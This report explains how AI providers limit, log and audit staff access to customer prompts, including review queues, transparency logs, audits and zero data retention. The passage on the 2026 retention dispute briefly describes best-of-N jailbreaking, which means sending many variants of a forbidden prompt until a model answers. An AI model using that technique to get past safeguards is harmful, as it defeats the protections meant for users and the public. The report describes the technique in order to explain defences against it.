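Microsoft allows authorised employees to read content from Foundry, its cloud service for AI models, only if its monitoring system has flagged the content or the content is part of a possibly abusive pattern. For customers in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also based there. Customers can apply to have human review switched off. OpenAI receives none of this content, even when the customer uses an OpenAI model, so if a customer buys the model from Microsoft, Microsoft's employees rather than OpenAI's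 might read its prompts. Microsoft has opted out of human abuse review for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into its office software.

### The exception for child abuse images

Employees may review suspected child sexual abuse material even under a contract where the provider otherwise stores nothing. Section 2258A of the US federal criminal code requires online providers that learn of apparent abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit that passes reports to the police. OpenAI, which notes that other frontier providers have the same duty, scans images and files when API customers submit them and keeps any suspect image for a person to check.

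The law requires providers to report such material but does not require them to search for it. OpenAI chooses to scan, and it must report apparent abuse once it knows of it. A provider that never scanned its zero-retention traffic would rarely learn of anything to report, though few companies would want to defend that decision in public.

Having a person look at the content before the provider files a report can protect innocent customers and help prosecutions. A classifier might mistake a parent's photo of a child's rash, sent to a medical app, for abuse, and a false report can lead the police to investigate an innocent family. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court held that the police needed a warrant to open images that Google had reported after an automated match, because no Google employee had looked at them first. Some other appeals courts have ruled the other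 way.

OpenAI says its experts review possible child abuse only after a classifier has flagged it, so a law firm that sends only the text of contracts should never trigger this exception.

### What counts as access

All these rules depend on what counts as a person reading customer content. A reviewer opening a chat counts, but some cases are less clear.

An app crashes while handling a long prompt, and the error report includes the prompt's first few hundred characters. An engineer reads them while fixing the bug. This is staff access because a person has viewed customer content, even though she wasn't looking for it. A provider can easily miss such access because the crash-reporting tool may lack the controls built into the review tool. OpenAI's consumer rules would permit the viewing as troubleshooting, but neither of Anthropic's exceptions would cover an engineer who did the same with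 a consumer's chat. The best remedy is to strip prompts from error reports before storing the reports.

Reading a model's summary of one customer's conversation should count as staff access, even if the reviewer never opens the conversation itself. A summary such as "user plans to leave her husband and asks how to protect her savings" still reveals the user's secret. By contrast, Anthropic says that Clio, its tool for studying how people use its products, shows employees only general patterns, applies a minimum group size, and gives them no access to raw conversations.

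Data should count as customer content if someone reading it could learn what a particular customer wrote. A report that 5,000 users asked about divorce this week would not reveal that, but a similar report about a firm with three users might reveal what one of them asked. A risk label alone, such as "fraud, medium severity", does not reveal what anyone wrote, so it is not customer content.

The hardest case is an employee who asks an AI agent to search stored conversations. If the agent returns passages and the employee reads them, that is clearly staff access. But if the employee asks whether anyone at a certain law firm has mentioned a certain company this month, and the agent answers "yes", the employee learns the most valuable fact in those conversations without reading any of them.

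Anthropic counts its safety systems as automated because no person can use them interactively. An employee can use an agent interactively by giving it instructions, so the provider should treat each of the agent's searches as access by the employee who ordered it, requiring the same permission and keeping the same record. The provider also needs to limit how much the agent reads, since an agent can read in a minute what would take a person weeks.

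### From alert to closed case

A rule against unnecessary reading works only if something stops people from breaking it. An invented case shows how the usual controls work together. A hospital toxicologist uses an app built on a model's API to ask how much of a certain pesticide would kill an adult and how long it stays detectable in the blood. A classifier flags the exchange as a possible plan to poison someone.

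The alert puts that exchange in a review queue. Only safety reviewers can open cases in the queue, because role-based access ties permissions to a job. A salesperson can't open them, and a reviewer who changes jobs loses access. The system assigns cases rather than letting reviewers pick them, which prevents a reviewer from looking up an ex-partner under the pretext of work.

The reviewer still can't see any text until she requests a just-in-time grant, giving the case number and her reason, and a second person approves it. An auditor needs the reason to distinguish her work from snooping later, and the second approval means that bribing one reviewer isn't enough. But second approval is easy to weaken in practice. A manager who approves 200 requests a day without looking at the alerts adds little protection.

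The grant lasts two hours and lets the reviewer open one exchange, which she retrieves by its ID number. If she could search freely, she could read every conversation that mentions the hospital. Without a time limit, old permissions would accumulate until every reviewer had standing access again.

She reads the exchange on a locked-down workstation, which won't run unapproved software or copy files to a memory stick. The review tool hides the customer's name and account and has no bulk export. On an ordinary laptop, the text could end up in an email or a spreadsheet, where none of these controls apply. Some risk remains even on the workstation, because she could still photograph the screen, and the text may still identify the customer after redaction (removing identifying details).

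The exchange is ambiguous, so the reviewer requests a second grant of access to read the earlier messages. They describe a farm worker in intensive care, so she marks the alert as false. If she had confirmed it, a second reviewer should have checked her decision before the company closed the account, because losing the service could badly hurt a hospital. Google and Microsoft also have reviewers confirm or correct the classifier's decisions, and Microsoft notifies the customer and takes action once abusive behaviour passes a threshold.

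When the case closes, the system withdraws any grant still open, and the provider deletes the exchange on its normal schedule. Her notes should record the decision without quoting the patient's history. Otherwise the case file becomes another copy of the conversation, often kept longer and under looser rules than the original.

Emergencies need a separate route. If a fault is showing some users other people's chats overnight, an engineer may need to look at real conversations before an approver is available. Emergency access, often called "break-glass" access, lets the engineer in at once but alerts the security team, expires quickly and requires someone else to review what the engineer did. A provider without such a route will tend to leave standing access in place. If the route is too convenient, people will use it to avoid asking for approval, so the provider should count how often they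 use it.

The four companies have published some of these controls and not others:

| Control | Where a company has documented it |
|---|---|
| Only authorised or designated staff | All four companies |
| Published reason for each viewing | Anthropic, for API content covered by its access record |
| Just-in-time approval by a manager | Microsoft, for Foundry |
| Retrieving single requests by ID | Microsoft, for Foundry |
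| Secure workstation | Microsoft, for Foundry |
| Dedicated review platform or controlled path | Google, for the Gemini API; Anthropic, for retained conversations with its most capable models |
| Removing account details or identifiers | Google, for consumer chats sent to service providers and for the free API tier; Microsoft, for consumer Copilot |
| Stated maximum length for a grant | Good practice only |
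| Ban on bulk export | Good practice only |
| Second reviewer before closing an account | Good practice only |
| Emergency access with later review | Good practice only |

"Good practice only" means that the companies do not promise the control in the rules compared here, though they may well use it. OpenAI, for instance, commits to technical access controls, logging and privacy training for anyone who reads consumer chats, but doesn't explain how a reviewer gets permission. Microsoft gives the fullest account, but its details apply to Foundry, not to consumer chats, where its rules are loosest.

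### Measuring the reduction

Just-in-time access can greatly reduce the time during which employees' accounts can be used to read customer content. If 200 engineers have standing access throughout a 720-hour month, the provider has 144,000 person-hours of possible access. Replacing this with 40 grants of two hours each reduces the total to 80 person-hours, a factor of 1,800. The engineers would have spent most of the 144,000 hours asleep or doing other work, but a thief with one engineer's password could have used that engineer's access at any time.

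Person-hours don't measure how much data each grant exposes. A reviewer who opens one conversation a minute can see at most 120 in two hours, so 40 grants expose no more than 4,800. But if one of those grants allows bulk export at 1,000 conversations a second, its holder can copy 7.2 million in the same two hours. A provider could therefore cut its person-hours by more than 99.9% without making the largest possible theft any harder.

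The calculation also leaves out anyone who can grant themselves access, such as an administrator of the permission system. To measure its exposure, a provider should record the largest number of conversations someone could read under each grant. It should also require a second person to approve both role changes and individual grants.

### Whether people should read flagged conversations at all

Mengyi Xu, a product lawyer at Anthropic, has called the tension between safety and privacy one of the "hardest questions" the company faces every day, according to Whitford's *Counsel for Anthropic, OpenAI flag privacy tradeoffs in AI safety* (2026). The first reason for human review is that even an accurate classifier produces many false alarms when real abuse is rare.

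A service might handle 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are seriously harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 95 harmful conversations and about 10,000 innocent ones. If the provider automatically closed every flagged account, it would punish more than 100 innocent customers for each guilty one.

OpenAI lets business customers investigate their own alerts and decide what to share if they appeal. That could work well for a hospital with a security team, which knows the toxicologist and can clear up the alert faster than a stranger could. It works badly when the customer is misusing the model and has a reason to explain the alert away. A provider could also have a second, more capable model check the first one's alerts. This would remove many mistakes, but the two models may make some of the same ones, and someone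 has to read at least a sample to find out.

Human review also matters when someone's life is threatened. If a user writes that he is bringing a gun to work tomorrow and names a colleague, closing his account doesn't protect the colleague. A reviewer can judge whether the message is fiction and, if it isn't, call the police. Reviewers will sometimes get this wrong too, and to find the few real threats they have to read many chats by people who are angry or in despair and would never hurt anyone. Some of those people might stop confiding in the model if they knew their chats were being read, and lose whatever help it was giving them.

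The main argument against human review is that every reader is one more person who can leak, take a bribe or snoop, as Ring employees did. Many organisations have also promised not to show some of their information to outsiders. OpenAI argues that letting a provider retain sensitive content for safety monitoring can conflict with these organisations' security obligations and their commitments to the people they serve. Strict controls reduce these risks but don't remove them, so customers with the most sensitive data have good reason to prefer automated monitoring, though they then have to do more of the work of correcting its mistakes.

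For most other customers, review of flagged conversations in serious categories seems worth the risk if the provider uses controls like those in the toxicologist's case. The same argument doesn't justify reading ordinary chats to improve a product, because leaving them unread puts nobody in danger. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all allow this kind of reading by default for consumers. Providers could instead rely on users who agree to share their conversations, as Anthropic does for feedback, although volunteers' chats may be less typical and so less useful for finding where a model goes wrong.

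## How staff access is recorded and audited

Rules about who may read customer content matter only if someone can find out when an employee breaks them. That requires an access log, a record of who viewed what, when and why, and someone to check it. The provider can review its own log, or an outside auditor can examine a sample of it. The provider can also send the customer a record of each view, or ask for the customer's approval before anyone views the content.

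| Check | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's own log review | One employee's pattern of views across all customers | Views that left no entry; anything the company chooses not to follow up |
| Outside auditor's sample | Whether staff usually follow the stated procedure | Rare abuse; anything outside the agreed scope and period |
| Record sent to the customer | That someone viewed a particular message, and the reason given | Whether the reason was true; views that left no entry |
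| Customer approval before access | A request, before anyone reads anything | Access that bypasses the approval process, for instance in an emergency |

The provider has the most information for reviewing staff access. Suppose a staff reviewer opens one conversation at each of four law firms in the same week, and all four firms are working on the same takeover. Each firm would see one unremarkable view, and only the provider would know that the same person made all four. Software can also check every log entry for warning signs, such as a missing case number or a view made after the case closed. Google Cloud, for example, runs automated audits of staff access in real time and alerts its security staff when log entries match signs of a threat.

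But alerts are useless if nobody follows them up, as the FTC alleged happened at Uber. A company also has a reason not to investigate thoroughly, since finding an abuse may oblige it to tell regulators and customers. Sending customers the record of staff access to their data makes it harder for the company to ignore suspicious access.

### Anthropic's record of each view

Anthropic's Access Transparency service sends some API customers an event, a short structured record, whenever a member of Anthropic's staff views their content. The events arrive through the Compliance API, a feed that companies use mainly to monitor their own users. When Anthropic opened that feed to API customers in March 2026, it covered events such as logins and the creation of API keys, according to Anthropic's *Audit Claude Platform activity with the Compliance API* (2026). By June it also included views by Anthropic's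 staff.

The sample event that Anthropic publishes has these main fields:

| Field | Value in the sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `accessed_at` | June 8, 2026, 17:12:06 UTC | When the person viewed the content |
| `created_at` | About three seconds later | When Anthropic recorded the view |
| `actor` | `anthropic_actor`, with an empty email address | Someone at Anthropic, never named |
| `accessor_department` | Safeguards | The team that person works for |
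| `reason_code` | `safety_review` | Why they viewed it |
| `resource_details` | A message ID | Which message they viewed |
| `organization_id` | An account ID | Which customer organisation the message belongs to |
| `transparency_log_leaf_index` | 41 | The event's position in a tamper-evident log, counting from zero |

The message ID is the most useful field, but only if the customer has saved the IDs that the API returns with each response. If the law firm stores each ID with the name of the client and the matter, it can tell within minutes that someone at Anthropic read the summary of the draft merger contract. Without those records, the firm can't tell which response was read.

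The reason has to come from a closed list of four codes:

| Code | What happened |
|---|---|
| `safety_review` | Someone viewed content in a safety or usage-policy investigation |
| `incident_response` | Someone viewed content while investigating an incident affecting the customer |
| `policy_violation_investigation` | Anthropic preserved content during an investigation of a policy violation |
| `csae_report` | Anthropic preserved content as evidence for a child safety report |

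"Closed" means that staff cannot type in their own reason, but Anthropic can add codes to the list as long as it updates the documentation. In June 2026 the list had only the first two codes, and Anthropic told customers that it preserved content only after a person had viewed it. Now an automated system can also trigger preservation, so a customer may get a preservation event with no view before it. The permitted reasons for a person to view content have not changed.

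The customer can't tell much from either of the two viewing codes about whether a particular view was justified. The code would be `safety_review` both for a reviewer checking a real alert about poisons and for one who used a weak alert as an excuse to read about a takeover. The customer can ask Anthropic for an explanation and look for oddities, such as a safety review of a message that contained only a spreadsheet formula.

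Telling the customer is also risky, because the customer is sometimes the suspect. Someone using the API to plan a crime would learn from a `safety_review` event that a person had read the plan. Anthropic limits this risk by offering the service only to organisations it has approved.

### What the record leaves out

Anthropic never discloses which employee viewed the content. It has a good reason, because a list of reviewers' names would help anyone looking for an employee to bribe or threaten. But a customer with 40 access events can't tell whether they came from one employee or 40. Labeling each event with a random code that stays the same for each employee would solve most of this problem without naming anyone.

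Events can arrive up to two business days after the view. If a reviewer opened the merger contract on the evening of Friday, September 4, 2026, the firm might not have heard until Wednesday, September 9, because the Monday was a US public holiday. By then a thief could have traded on the deal. Customers can also miss late events altogether. Most entries in the feed appear within about a minute, so a customer's software might mistakenly fetch each hour's entries only once. Anthropic advises customers to overlap their searches by at least two business days.

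Automated processing doesn't generate access events, so software may have analysed the content even if the feed is empty. Omitting classifiers that run on every prompt is reasonable, because logging each run would make the few events that involve people hard to find. But when an AI agent searches stored conversations on an employee's behalf, its searches amount to access by that employee. Anthropic has no category for such agents, whereas Google Cloud already records its AI support agents' actions in the same log as those of its human staff, with "Support Agent" as the job title and the country left unknown.

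The largest gaps are whole products. Access Transparency covers prompts and responses sent through Anthropic's main API, including Claude Code sessions that use an API key. It also covers Claude Platform on AWS, a version of the service sold through Amazon. It doesn't cover:

- chat subscriptions, whether for consumers or businesses, including Claude Enterprise
- Cowork and Claude in Chrome
- the batch service, which processes large numbers of requests together, and the file storage service
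- the testing page in Anthropic's developer console
- Claude bought through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry

Customers get a record of staff views for the same features for which Anthropic offers zero data retention, where it may store little. The record does not cover file storage or chat, where content can stay for months. It is most valuable to API customers who use Anthropic's most capable models, because the company normally insists on keeping their content.

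Customers must request the service, and it reliably covers only content sent after Anthropic enables it. It isn't available to companies that resell access to Claude inside their own platforms, though they can ask Anthropic to discuss their case. A hospital that uses Claude through a medical software company would therefore have no record of its own and would have to rely on that company's promises and Anthropic's.

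### Google, Microsoft and OpenAI

Google Cloud offers a similar record, also called Access Transparency, and turns it on by default for every organisation. According to Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs*, each entry includes the employee's job family, their employer, the country where their desk is and the country they connected from. A customer worried about foreign intelligence services would want to know if someone read its data from abroad, and Anthropic's events would not show this. Google's entries also include any support case number, so the customer can check that its own staff opened the case.

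Google's five reason codes for staff access allow more than Anthropic's two. They cover support requested by the customer, maintenance started by Google, responses to outages, legal demands, and reviews for security, fraud or abuse. A `DATA_READ` entry in Google Cloud's logs means that an employee had permission to read customer data, but they may not have read it.

Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* lists exceptions to the record. Access is left out when the law forbids Google to notify the customer, when Google's employee got access through the customer's own permission settings, and when automated systems run code that several people have reviewed. Access Transparency covers generative AI on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building with models, except for some features such as support for customers' own software containers. In October 2025, Google extended the service to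 views of Gemini app data for support purposes, according to Devicebase's *Gemini app data now included in Access Transparency, Access Management* (2025), which reproduces a Google notice to administrators. Anthropic's equivalent still excludes business chat.

Google Cloud customers can also use Access Approval to require their consent before Google staff access their data. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval*, the employee sends a request, and an administrator at the customer approves or refuses it. The customer can revoke an approval at any time. If nobody answers, Google Cloud continues to deny access, and an approval given for a support case ends when the case closes. In an urgent outage, the system may approve a request automatically, but it logs the approval.

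Microsoft's version is Customer Lockbox, which it runs separately for Azure, its cloud platform, and Microsoft 365. In Azure, an engineer who can't solve a problem with ordinary tools first requests just-in-time access, which a manager at Microsoft may have to approve. If the work requires customer data, the customer has four days to approve the request before it expires. Microsoft lists OpenAI among the supported services, and Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent guide to the company's products, confirms that this includes Azure OpenAI. But in the Power Platform, Microsoft's toolkit for building business apps, Customer Lockbox doesn't cover features powered by Azure OpenAI unless a feature's documentation says otherwise.

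In Microsoft 365, Lockbox covers conversations with Copilot. The customer has 12 hours to respond to an engineer's access request, and if the customer approves, the engineer gets at most four hours of access. Microsoft logs the engineer's actions under the name "Microsoft Operator", with the IP address of the machine.

| | Anthropic | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure | Microsoft 365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
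| How the customer gets it | On request, if eligible | Record on by default; approval optional | Customer turns it on; needs a paid support plan | Customer turns it on; included in the E5 plan |
| Approval before access | No | Yes, if turned on | Yes | Yes |
| If the customer doesn't respond | Not applicable | Access stays denied | Request expires after 4 days | Request expires after 12 hours |
| What identifies the employee | Team | Job family, employer and countries | Not specified | "Microsoft Operator" and IP address |

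Of the four checks, only customer approval can stop an employee from viewing customer data. It works best for support, where the customer knows about the problem and wants it fixed. It works poorly for safety reviews, because a customer who was misusing the model could refuse. Microsoft therefore lets Azure engineers skip approval in emergencies, which include investigating a security or abuse incident. Legal demands don't trigger an approval request either, nor does accidental exposure, such as when a network engineer captures traffic to trace a fault and some of it turns out to be customer data. So even if a bank turns on Lockbox, Microsoft staff may still read its prompts without asking. The review of flagged prompts, which is probably the main reason a person would read them, appears to fall under the exception for abuse.

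Approval also moves some of the risk to the customer. An administrator who gets requests every week may stop reading them, and attackers can imitate the requests. Microsoft 365's Lockbox emails never contain a link that requires the customer to sign in, so an administrator can treat any email with such a link as a fake. But Azure's emails contain a link to the approval page.

OpenAI doesn't appear to offer customers any record of its own staff viewing their data. The logs it does offer cover the customer's own people. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* describes append-only logs of a company's ChatGPT workspace, meaning that entries can be added but not changed. Elastic, which sells software for searching such logs, lists their categories, including role changes, connections to other apps, and messages between users and the assistant. None of these categories covers access by OpenAI's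 employees. A law firm could use the logs to find out that one of its trainees had asked ChatGPT about a merger, but not that an OpenAI engineer had read the answer.

In August 2026, OpenAI previewed a system designed to let its staff view only brief alerts. In a related arrangement, OpenAI stores content in encrypted logs that people may review only if the law requires it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a comparable system that is in development for large customers and would send alerts directly to the customer's own staff.

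If these designs do prevent staff from viewing customer data, they are better than a log, which can only tell the customer about a view after it has happened. But the customer still has to trust that the designs work, and a record of exceptions would help. For example, OpenAI has not described any log event that would tell an innocent customer with zero data retention that staff had examined one of their images as suspected child abuse material.

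### How a transparency log exposes tampering

A customer that receives an ordinary log has to trust the provider not to rewrite it. A transparency log is an append-only, signed list of access events that a customer can check for later changes. Anthropic offers one in beta to Access Transparency customers, with a separate log for each organisation.

The log relies on hashes. A hash function turns any data into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. Changing a single letter of the data produces a completely different hash, and with a good hash function nobody can find two pieces of data that share one. The IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, describes the usual structure in a draft on a related use of such logs. The log hashes each event and combines the hashes in pairs to form a tree, in which each parent is the hash of its two children.

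For eight events, A to H, the tree looks like this:

```
                  ABCDEFGH
                /          \
            ABCD            EFGH
           /    \          /    \
         AB      CD      EF      GH
        /  \    /  \    /  \    /  \
       A    B  C    D  E    F  G    H
```

AB is the hash of A's and B's hashes combined, ABCD is the hash of AB and CD, and so on. The hash at the top, called the root, depends on every event in the log. The provider signs the root and gives it to the customer.

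Suppose the law firm has received event C, which records a view of the merger contract, and wants to confirm that it is in the log. The provider sends an inclusion proof consisting of three hashes: D, AB and EFGH. The firm then does the following:

1. It computes the hash of its own copy of event C.
2. It combines C with D to get CD.
3. It combines AB with CD to get ABCD.
4. It combines ABCD with EFGH to get the root.

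If the result matches the signed root, event C is in the log exactly as the firm received it. The firm can check this without seeing the other seven events. Each extra hash doubles the number of events the proof can cover, so a log of about a million events needs only 20 hashes.

A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log contains everything in an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Say the firm saved the signed root, the hash of ABCD and EF, when the log had six events. The log now has eight events and a new root, and the provider sends the hashes ABCD, EF and GH. The firm combines ABCD with EF and checks that it gets the old root. It then combines EF with GH, combines ABCD with the result, and checks that it gets the new root. If both match, the provider has only added G and H.

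If the provider had changed the reason in event C from `safety_review` to `incident_response`, the hash of C would be different, and so would CD, ABCD and the root. If it had deleted C, D would have moved into C's place and every later event would have shifted too. In either case, the provider couldn't find three hashes that produced both the old root and the new one. The firm could also show a court the two contradictory signed roots.

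This works only if the firm kept the old root somewhere the provider can't reach. A customer that downloads a new root each time and discards the previous one can't detect whether the provider rewrote the log between downloads. The provider could also keep two versions of the log, one for the customer and another for its auditor. The usual defence is to have independent witnesses check and countersign each root, so that everyone can confirm they have the same one.

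Customers can do a simpler check with the position numbers. If a customer has the events at positions 41 and 43 but not 42, it should ask where the missing one is. It needs to fetch both views and preservations first, since both have positions in the log. Even for events that are present, the guarantee doesn't cover those from before Anthropic created the organisation's log, nor does it cover one of the fields that identify the customer's workspace.

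*Transparency Logs*, a guide from transparency.dev, a project that develops software for such logs, says people tend to stop checking too soon. It separates checking that the operator is running the log correctly from checking that the entries are acceptable. For access events, someone at the law firm still has to read event C and ask why a safety reviewer needed to see a merger contract.

### Views that nobody logged

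A transparency log can't reveal access that was never recorded in it. If an engineer restores a backup to a test machine that doesn't send access events, then reads five contracts there, the log gains no entries. Every inclusion and consistency proof will still succeed because nobody has changed anything in the log.

Anthropic tells customers that an empty feed means no human at the company has viewed their content. That is true only if every route to the content generates an event. Anthropic has built event recording into the internal tools that can reach covered content, which is the right approach, but outsiders can't check that its list of tools is complete. The routes most likely to be missing are through backups, error reports and temporary copies made during an outage.

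A provider can narrow this gap by having the system that holds the decryption key release text only after the access has been logged. To avoid leaving a trace, an employee would then have to break the key system rather than just find a forgotten tool that doesn't log access. Similarly, Google Cloud customers can require that an approval be signed with their own key before Google processes an access request.

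A customer that controls the encryption key can also check the access events against a second record, because its cloud service logs each time the provider uses the key. Heavy key use on a Sunday night when the customer had sent no requests, for example, would be worth asking about. The comparison isn't conclusive, though. Anthropic keeps keys in memory for short periods, so a staff member may view data without creating a separate log entry. Automated systems also use the same key, so an entry doesn't necessarily mean that a person viewed anything.

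Auditors could also test the recording directly. They could place marked conversations in a test account, have engineers open them by every route they can think of, including a restored backup, and count how many of those accesses were logged. If the engineers open 20 conversations by 20 different routes and only 17 accesses are logged, the provider has three routes to fix. The test can't find a route that nobody thought to try, but customers would learn much more from it than from an assurance that all the tools keep logs.

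### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits cover

Most customers never see an access log and rely on outside audits instead. Providers mention SOC 2 and ISO 27001 most often. OpenAI says it has both, along with three related ISO certifications for cloud security, personal data in the cloud and privacy management.

Accounting firms write SOC 2 reports under standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company describes its system and controls, and the auditor gives an opinion on them. In a Type I report, the auditor considers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. Type II is much more useful for assessing staff access, because a company can write a good approval procedure and then not follow it.

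Every SOC 2 report must cover security, and the company can choose to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. OpenAI (2026) says it "successfully completed" an audit covering security and confidentiality, but customers can learn little from this because SOC 2 has no pass mark. An auditor can give a favourable overall opinion and still list controls that failed some tests. Customers need to read that list of exceptions, which they can usually get only after signing a confidentiality agreement.

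ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certification body checks whether the company identifies its risks, chooses controls for them, and reviews whether those controls work. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. The company decides which parts of its business the certificate covers and must justify leaving out any of the standard's listed controls. Customers typically receive the certificate and perhaps the list of controls, but not the detailed test results in a SOC 2 Type II report.

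In both cases, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. The reports still have some value, because an accounting firm could lose its licence for inventing results. But a company can replace an auditor it finds too demanding, and the auditor knows it. The company also has a large say in what the auditor examines. If a provider leaves its crash-reporting tool out of the system description, the auditor won't test who can read the prompts in it.

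The name of an audit can also mislead customers. Microsoft tells them that Lockbox for Microsoft 365 is part of a SOC 1 report. SOC 1 covers controls that matter for customers' financial accounts, so it isn't the obvious place to look for assurance about privacy. Microsoft also cites SSAE 16, an auditing standard that American accountants replaced in 2017, which suggests this part of its guidance is old. For Azure, Microsoft cites SOC 2 audits of the controls on its staff's access to customer data.

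### Why a sample of 25 misses rare abuse

Auditors rarely check every entry in a log. For a control used many times a day, they often test a few dozen cases, commonly 25.

Suppose a provider's staff viewed customer content 12,000 times in a year, and 1% of those views, or 120, were unjustified. An auditor who checked a random sample of 25 views would have about a 78% chance (0.99^25) of finding none of the unjustified ones.

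If one view in a hundred were unjustified, the auditor would need to sample 299 views to have a 95% chance of catching at least one unjustified view. If only one in a thousand were unjustified, the auditor would need to sample 2,995, or about a quarter of the year's total.

A clean sample of 25 makes it unlikely that staff ignore the procedure most of the time, but with 95% confidence it rules out only failure rates above about 11%. At that rate, more than 1,300 of 12,000 views would be failures. Auditors use samples of this size to check whether a control generally works, not to catch one dishonest employee.

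Even these figures are too favourable, because the auditor may not recognise an unjustified view of a conversation. The auditor usually checks only that the view had a case number, a reason and an approval. A bribed reviewer who looks up a company under a real safety alert would have all three. The auditor doesn't normally read the conversation to judge whether the alert was a pretext, and doing so would mean one more person reading the customer's conversation.

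If an auditor samples grants of access instead of individual views, a grant used to read a thousand conversations counts as one item, the same as a grant used to read one. The Ring employee who watched thousands of recordings might have appeared as a single item, which would be easy to miss. Choosing the largest and most unusual cases would catch more abuse than choosing at random, but it would no longer show how common abuse was overall.

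Standard audit reports, such as SOC 2, have other limits. The auditor checks the controls that the company describes, so the report doesn't prove that the company logs every time staff view data. The report covers a period that has already ended, often months before the customer reads it, and doesn't measure whether the controls would stop a foreign intelligence service. A SOC 2 report on the systems that serve customers may also leave out the ones that store model weights.

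OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) lets a customer audit the company at most once a year, at the customer's own expense, and only to the extent that data protection law requires. The audit must be necessary to check OpenAI's compliance and must disrupt its business as little as possible. Where the law allows, OpenAI may offer a summary of its existing audit reports instead. The findings count as OpenAI's confidential information, so a bank that discovered staff had viewed its data without justification might not be free to warn other customers.

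## Zero retention, customer-held keys and content that staff cannot read

Logs and audits help catch staff who misuse their access to customer content, but they leave that access in place. A provider can also design its systems so that staff cannot read the content. A dishonest employee who could have broken a rule against looking with a few clicks would then first have to steal a key or alter the system, which is harder and more likely to leave traces.

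Many arrangements that providers describe as private fall between the two. A customer can compare them by asking what a dishonest engineer at the provider would have to do to read last week's merger contract.

### What zero data retention covers

Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that under zero data retention (ZDR), the company does not store prompts or responses on disk after the API returns its response, apart from stated exceptions. Until then, the text is in the server's memory and automated classifiers check it. ZDR therefore removes the archive of past requests, but the provider's servers still process each new request in readable form. An engineer trying to steal a customer's contracts could not retrieve one submitted last week and would have to intercept the next one while the model was processing it.

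The exceptions take up much more space than the rule:

- **Whole products.** Anthropic's original arrangement, which it now calls Legacy ZDR, excludes its consumer plans, its business chat products, its developer console and Claude for Excel. OpenAI's doesn't apply to people on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans of ChatGPT, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*.
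- **Features that need storage.** Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days, data from its code-running tool for up to 30 days, and uploaded files until they expire or the customer deletes them.
- **Other companies' tools.** If the model fetches a web page, the site's owner may keep a record of the request.
- **Law and safety.** Anthropic may store content to comply with the law or to combat misuse, and it always keeps the results of its safety classifiers. OpenAI keeps images that may show child abuse.
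- **The most capable models.** Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models need 30 days of retention unless the company agrees otherwise.

Customers can fall into these exceptions without noticing. Suppose the law firm has ZDR and one of its developers uploads the merger contract through Anthropic's file storage feature instead of pasting the text into the prompt. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block features outside ZDR, so the upload may well succeed and the contract stay on Anthropic's servers. Recent versions of the web search tool also fall outside ZDR by default because they run code to filter the results, though the developer can switch the filtering off. ZDR doesn't carry over to a new organisation created under the same account.

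Anthropic could prevent most of these mistakes by having its API refuse ZDR customers' requests that use an ineligible feature. The API already refuses most such requests from customers covered by HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and returns an error naming the feature. Until ZDR customers get the same protection, they should check each feature their software uses and ask about more than prompts and responses. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* suggests asking about logs, metadata, telemetry (automatic reports on how software is running) and safety signals.

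ZDR is worth this trouble because it greatly reduces what a thief can take. A service that handles a million requests a day and stores them for 30 days always has 30 million requests on its disks. An intruder who gets in for one hour could start copying all of them. Under ZDR, if each request takes ten seconds, only about 116 are in memory at any moment. To collect 7 million, an intruder would have to capture everything that passes through for a week without being detected. With 30-day storage, the same intruder would leave with 37 million.

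Exceptions for flagged content can create a separate archive. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years under its general policy. If classifiers flagged one request in a thousand and the provider kept them all for two years, it would hold 730,000 requests. That is far fewer than 30 million, but an unusually large share would be embarrassing or dangerous, and many would have been flagged by mistake.

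### The 2026 dispute over 30 days of storage

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, even for customers whose contracts gave them zero data retention (ZDR). The two share an underlying model, and Fable has extra safeguards. Customers could keep ZDR for older models, but they had to switch on retention to use the new ones, for example in one workspace (a subdivision of their account).

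Anthropic justified the rule by citing attacks that cannot be detected from a single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping the model will answer one. Spying campaigns and data extortion can also look harmless when each request is viewed alone.

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning, also declined to run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. In an August risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic conceded that the rule would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not do the same, but called it essential.

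OpenAI instead announced on August 19 that it would keep offering zero data retention (ZDR) for its frontier models, and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Automated software looks for patterns across a customer's related requests, but the content stays on customer-controlled infrastructure. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it would store the content itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have. Early testers included Microsoft and Databricks, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

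The next day Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its rule, and on September 1 Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The data is still kept for 30 days, but customers can store it in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers, including large US banks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that these were large buyers who chose to take part, so their approval doesn't show what smaller customers would want.

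| | Who stores the content | Who holds the keys | What the provider learns from an alert | Who investigates |
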